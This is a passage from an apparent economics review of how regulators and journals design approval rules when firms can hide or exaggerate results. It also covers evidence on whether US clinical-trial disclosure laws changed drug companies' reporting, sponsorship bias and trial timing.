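Regulators also want to avoid criticism, from politicians for approving a harmful drug and from patients for delaying a good one. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) studies a regulator that has no prior about a product's quality and wants to minimize the worst criticism it could face. The company knows more about its product than the regulator does, pays for the trials and shows only the successful ones.

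Malladi starts with the case where the company has no credible evidence. Suppose a drug could be up to 30 points better than the existing treatment or up to 10 points worse. Full approval risks 10 points of criticism, and rejection risks 30. If the regulator lets three-quarters of patients use the drug, the worst criticism is 7.5 points either way (three-quarters of 10, or a quarter of 30). So a regulator that fears criticism will restrict or delay approval even when it isn't waiting for new information.

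When companies can show successful trials, the regulator offers more approval for more evidence. How much evidence a company shows depends on the ratio of its costs to what approval is worth to it. Successful trials cost less to produce when the product is good, but also when each trial is cheap, and good marketing makes approval worth more even for a bad product. The regulator therefore can't screen out every bad product, although it can in Tetenov's model. Malladi cites a study in which the FDA's review delays rose with the ratio of a company's costs to its revenue, but not with its costs alone.

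The rule changes again if critics also blame the regulator for the cost of trials. The regulator then grants some approval to companies that show no evidence, which reduces the evidence stronger companies need. To keep weaker companies from imitating stronger ones, each increase in approval has to require evidence that would cost a weaker company as much as the increase is worth to it. If every company gets 20% approval without evidence, a strong company needs evidence for only 60 points of approval, instead of 80, to reach 80%. The regulator may also never grant immediate full approval, even to a company willing to prove that its product is better, because the last increase would add more in trial costs than it would remove in criticism. Malladi sees the same reasoning in "regulatory sandboxes", in which financial regulators allow new products on a small scale without much evidence.

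### Tolerating some manipulation

A journal editor faces a similar problem with researchers who want to publish. In *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind*, Jagadeesan and Viviano (2024) study how an editor should choose which results to publish when researchers can exaggerate them, though doing so has some downside for the researchers, and readers take published results at face value.

Suppose the journal publishes any result of at least 2 standard errors, and a researcher who exaggerates by one standard error loses as much as a publication is worth. Everyone with a result between 1 and 2 will then exaggerate it to 2. The journal could stop this by raising the chance of publication steadily, for example from 0% at 1.5 to 100% at 2.5. Exaggerating by 0.1 would then raise the chance of publication by at most 10 percentage points, which would only offset the loss from exaggerating.

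The best rule in Jagadeesan and Viviano's model has this form, with a higher cut-off for certain publication and a random chance of publication just below it. It still leaves room for manipulation. Some results that deserve publication now fall below the higher cut-off, and the journal does better if researchers exaggerate these slightly to improve their chances. The harm to readers grows with the square of the exaggeration, so an exaggeration of 0.1 does a twenty-fifth as much harm as one of 0.5. The benefit of publishing useful results outweighs the harm from a little exaggeration.

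A drug regulator would find it hard to defend approving drugs at random, and is usually more suspicious than the readers in this model. The argument about research costs carries over more easily. If an experiment costs a researcher 40% of what a publication is worth, the journal has to publish at least 40% of such experiments or nobody will run them. If only 25% of the results would be useful to readers, the other 15% waste their attention. An observational study that costs the researcher 10% of a publication's value avoids this problem because the journal needs to publish only 10% of such studies. When attention is scarce and experiments are expensive enough, Jagadeesan and Viviano find that the journal should accept observational studies even though researchers can manipulate them.

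## Have disclosure rules changed what drug companies report?

The models of disclosure suggest that a law forcing companies to report every trial should leave fewer failures hidden. It might also lead companies to run fewer trials, because they could no longer hide a bad result. The United States has had a law of this kind since 2007, so researchers can compare both predictions with what companies did.

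### What does the law require?

The US trial registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, and registration was mostly voluntary at first. Medical journals acted before Congress did. From 2005, a committee of leading editors agreed to publish only trials that had registered before enrolling patients. Congress then passed the FDA Amendments Act of 2007. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, summarise its main demands:

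- Whoever is responsible for a trial must register it within 21 days of enrolling the first participant.
- If the FDA has approved the product, they must post summary results within a year of the trial's completion.

The law covers trials beyond Phase 1 that have a US site or test a US-made product, if they began after 27 September 2007 or were still running on 26 December that year. *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov* explains that the results must give figures for each arm of the trial, and any appropriate significance tests, for every main and secondary outcome.

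The approval condition allowed a company that abandoned a failed drug to keep its results private. The Final Rule, a regulation in force since January 2017, specified which trials the law covers and extended the reporting requirement to unapproved products, although a company can ask for a delay while it seeks approval. The fine for breaking the rules can exceed $10,000 a day for each trial, and a researcher can also lose federal funding.

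The law barely changes what the FDA sees, since an application for approval must already include all the company's data. Doctors, patients and rival companies gain the most from the registry.

### How many trials comply?

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked every trial whose results were due under the Final Rule by September 2019. Of 4,209 trials, 41% had reported on time, 23% had reported late, and 36% (1,523 trials) had not reported. Companies complied more often than universities and hospitals, and trials run by the US government had the worst record, with 31% on time. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion in fines, but found no sign that it had collected any.

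Some of these results probably go unreported through neglect. Government agencies reported least often even though they have no drug to sell, and Adda and colleagues point out that posting results is a long process that some researchers never get round to. But among trials that missed their deadline, those sponsored by companies were more likely than others to stay unreported, which is also consistent with companies hiding results.

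Reporting has improved a little since then. An internal FDA analysis (2026) found that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the law had no results on the registry, compared with 36% in the 2019 study, though the two counts may not cover quite the same trials. On 30 March 2026 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Its commissioner accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results, but some of those trials had public funding.

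The reminders asked for voluntary compliance. According to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, the FDA had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2021. A company that doesn't report a failed trial still runs little risk of a fine.

### Do companies report more of their failures?

Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues found in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* that the share of completed Phase 2 trials with results on the registry within two years rose from 68% before the Final Rule to 78% after it. The share rose from 60% to 75% for unsuccessful trials and from 85% to 92% for successful ones.

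The registry therefore overstates success less than it did. If 30% of Phase 2 trials succeed, about 38% of the results on the registry would have been successes at the old reporting rates, and about 34% would be at the new ones. The rule probably caused this change, because it directly governs reporting and the rates rose when it took effect.

Trials behind approved drugs show a larger change after the 2007 law. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) examines 142 trials behind 37 drugs for neurological and psychiatric conditions. *Association of the FDA Amendment Act with trial registration, publication* makes the same comparison for 183 trials of drugs for heart disease and diabetes. The FDA approved the drugs in both studies between 2005 and 2014.

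| Measure | Brain and mental health: before the law | After | Heart disease and diabetes: before the law | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 101 | 41 | 105 | 78 |
| Registered | 64% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Published in a journal | 90% | 100% | 89% | 97% |

Before the law, neuropsychiatric trials with positive results were 1.5 times as likely to be published in a journal as those with negative or unclear results, and 2.5 times as likely to be published without a misleading account of their findings. After the law, all the neuropsychiatric trials were published, and the positive ones were 1.2 times as likely to be published without a misleading account, a difference that could be due to chance. In the heart and diabetes trials, the share of published accounts that agreed with the FDA reviewer's interpretation rose from 84% to 97%.

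These comparisons are weaker evidence of the law's effect than they appear. Journals had started to require registration two years before the law, and attitudes to transparency were also changing. Drugs approved by 2014 on trials begun after 2007 must also have moved quickly, and quick approvals tend to rest on good results. FDA reviewers judged 91% of the later heart and diabetes trials positive, compared with 76% of the earlier ones, so there were only seven disappointing later trials that companies could have either reported or hidden.

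### Do fewer trials succeed once researchers must register?

A company that doesn't have to name its main outcome in advance can measure several and report whichever looks best. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, studied 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later.

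Kaplan and Irvin think registration is the most likely explanation. All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one, so researchers could have claimed success in nearly half of them if they had been free to choose which outcome to emphasize.

The timing weakens this explanation. According to the start dates in the paper, 18 of the 25 later trials began before the registry opened in 2000, so their researchers registered them before publishing but not before starting. Registration also coincided with other changes around 2000, including better ordinary care, which leaves a new treatment less room to help. The study can't show how much of the drop from 57% to 8% registration caused.

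### Does it matter who pays for the trial?

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) studies how sponsorship affects results by comparing trials of the same drugs with different funders, which comes close to changing only who pays for a trial. For example, Wyeth funded 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials that others funded.

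The method accounts for differences in how the comparison groups responded. In trials of the antidepressant paroxetine sponsored by its maker, 47% of patients responded to the drug and 31% to a placebo, a gap of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, 25% responded to the drug and 23% to the placebo, a gap of 2 points. Sponsorship is therefore associated with a 14-point larger advantage for paroxetine.

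Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug looked 0.17 standard deviations better when its maker was involved in the trial. That is about half of the average drug's advantage over the weakest treatment in its trial (usually a placebo, if there was one), which was 0.35 standard deviations. On average, 24% of drugs showed a statistically significant advantage, and sponsored drugs were 10 percentage points more likely to show one.

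Oostrom also found that companies tend to test better drugs against weaker competitors. This can't explain her result, because she compares only trials of the same pairs of drugs. Companies also tend to run their trials earlier in a drug's life, when an unusually lucky result may have just won it approval. Adjusting for this reduces the effect from 0.17 to 0.14. Funders weren't assigned at random, but this is the most plausibly causal evidence on what companies publish.

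The difference seems to arise mostly after the trials end. Sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same drugs were similar in size, length, dose and the patients they enrolled. These features explain about 4% of the difference, though the true share could be as high as 45%. Sponsored trials were much more likely to be published in a journal when the drug did well, while the result had little effect on whether unsponsored trials were published.

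To estimate how much publication matters, Oostrom looked at registered antidepressant trials and found results for fewer than one in four. She then assumed that each trial in her data had three unseen counterparts, similar to the 77 unpublished trials she had obtained. Adding them would remove about 90% of the sponsorship effect. If only the unpublished trials had unseen counterparts, adding them would remove about half. Both estimates depend on how well the 77 trials represent the unseen ones.

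The sponsorship effect was 0.22 for trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 for later ones. It was about zero for trials registered in advance. This fits the idea that registration makes it harder to hide results, but only 12% of the trials in the sample were registered, and the 2007 law and changing norms could also have reduced the effect. Oostrom says it is difficult to separate these explanations. There is good evidence that sponsorship changes published results, but only suggestive evidence that registration removed the effect.

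She also calculates that removing the sponsorship effect would cut the approval rate for these drugs from 77% to 70%, if approval depended on it. That drop seems too large, because most of the trials took place after approval and the FDA reviews a company's unpublished trials along with its published ones. Doctors who rely on journals are more exposed to the sponsorship effect.

### Why do so many Phase 3 trials succeed?

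Adda and colleagues looked for traces of selection in the registry itself. They collected 12,621 p-values for the main outcomes of 4,977 Phase 2 and Phase 3 drug trials, using the registry as it stood in August 2019. If companies were nudging disappointing results over the line, p-values would pile up just below 5%. They don't, although they do in studies of academic journals. (One company, Colgate-Palmolive, had reported a p-value of exactly 0.05 for 137 of its 150 results. The researchers took this for a reporting mistake and left the company out.)

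They did find that the share of significant results in company-run trials rose from 45.7% in Phase 2 to 70.6% in Phase 3. In trials run by universities, government agencies and other non-commercial sponsors, the share was about 35% in both phases.

At least part of this has an innocent explanation. Companies are more likely to continue with drugs that look promising, which Adda and colleagues call selective continuation. Suppose 45 of 100 Phase 2 results are significant, and companies continue with 40% of those drugs and 20% of the rest. That leaves 18 drugs with significant results and 11 without. If every drug then did exactly as well in Phase 3, 62% of the Phase 3 results would be significant, even if companies reported all of them.

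To measure how much selective continuation explains, the researchers read the protocols of 1,773 Phase 2 trials and looked for later Phase 3 trials of the same drug for the same condition. They estimated how the chance of continuing to Phase 3 rises with the strength of the Phase 2 result. They then weighted each Phase 2 result by that chance to show what Phase 3 results would look like if selective continuation were the only difference between the phases.

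| Company running the trial | Rise in significant results from Phase 2 to Phase 3 | Explained by selective continuation | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest by revenue | 21.9 points | 18.5 points | 3.4 points |
| All others | 25.8 points | 7.4 points | 18.4 points |

The unexplained 3.4 points for the largest companies could be due to chance. Smaller companies move drugs on to Phase 3 more often, even after weak Phase 2 results, so their choice of which drugs to continue explains less of their success in Phase 3. The number of Phase 3 results from these companies also jumps at the 5% significance threshold and stays higher well beyond it. This suggests that some companies leave out trials that miss the threshold. The contrast between large and small companies remained under 56 definitions of "large".

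The method assumes that a drug's Phase 3 result will on average be as strong as its Phase 2 result. But Phase 3 trials are larger, which makes a working drug's result more convincing, while promising Phase 2 results tend to overstate a drug's effect. These two errors have opposite effects and may not cancel out equally for large and small companies, so I would not read the 18.4 points as the share of results that small companies hide.

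The gap is a good reason for the FDA to check smaller companies first, as Adda and colleagues recommend. Most of their data come from trials conducted after 2007, so the study can show how much selection remained under a weakly enforced law but not how much the law reduced it.

### What do the published rejection letters add?

When the FDA turns down an application, it sends the company a "complete response letter" that lists the problems. For decades the agency kept most of these letters private, and outsiders had to rely on the company's own account. In July 2025 it published about 200 letters from 2020 to 2024, all for products it later approved. That September it added 89 more, for applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn, and promised to release new letters soon after sending them. It blacks out trade secrets and other confidential business information.

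Investors, doctors and researchers can now compare a company's announcement with the FDA's reasons. FDA researchers led by Peter Lurie made this comparison privately in 2015 for 61 letters, and found that companies' press releases matched only 14% of the letters' statements. Thirty-two of the letters asked for a new trial of safety or efficacy, and press releases mentioned that request in 19 cases. Outsiders can also use the letters to check how strictly the FDA applies its approval standards, for example how often it rejects a drug for having only one convincing trial.

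They don't contain the full trial data, and they can't reveal trials of drugs that companies never submitted for approval. The first batch was also skewed, since every product in it eventually succeeded. It is too early to say whether publication has made companies' announcements more honest.

### Do companies run fewer trials?

Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, found that after the 2007 law companies suspended more of their ongoing drug projects and started fewer new ones. They compared projects for which little information was public before the law with projects for which more was, since the law should affect the first group most. This is better evidence that the law caused the change than a simple before-and-after comparison, because a general slump in drug development should affect both groups. They conclude that companies mainly reacted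 to news of their rivals' failures, and reacted more strongly when money was tight.

The Final Rule may have slowed companies down as well. Cunningham and colleagues found that the median Phase 2 trial took about 700 days before 2017 and about 900 days afterwards. The share of Phase 1 trials that led to another trial within a year fell from nearly 70% to below 50%.

They attribute this to companies waiting to see each other's results. Suppose a $20 million trial has a 30% chance of a success worth $100 million, so running it now gains $10 million on average. Suppose also that a rival is testing a similar drug and that waiting reduces the value of a success to $90 million. If the rival succeeds, the company's chance of success rises to 65%, and if the rival fails, it falls to 15% and the trial is no longer worth running. If the rival's result is certain to become public, waiting gains about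 $12 million on average, so the company waits. If the result will stay secret, waiting gains only $7 million, so the company starts now.

The slowdown is only a before-and-after comparison, and some trials that began after 2017 overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic. The stronger evidence is that, only from 2017 onward, companies were less likely to start a Phase 2 trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported. Competition also gives companies a reason for secrecy unrelated to the regulator. Kao (2022), in *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition*, found that companies in more competitive markets are less likely to disclose their results.

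These studies give some support to the prediction of fewer trials, but for a different reason. In the models, a company avoids a trial because everyone would see its own bad result. In the studies, it holds back because it can see, or soon will see, another company's result. Dropping a drug after a similar one has failed spares patients a pointless trial, while waiting for a rival can delay a drug that works. Menghan Wang's finding, mentioned earlier, also points the other way.

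None of these studies isolates the fear of exposure that the models rely on. A researcher could do so by looking at follow-up studies of drugs already on sale, where a company has sales to lose and can choose not to run a trial. The existing studies also don't test whether fuller disclosure improves approval decisions, because the FDA could see the data in a company's application both before and after the law.
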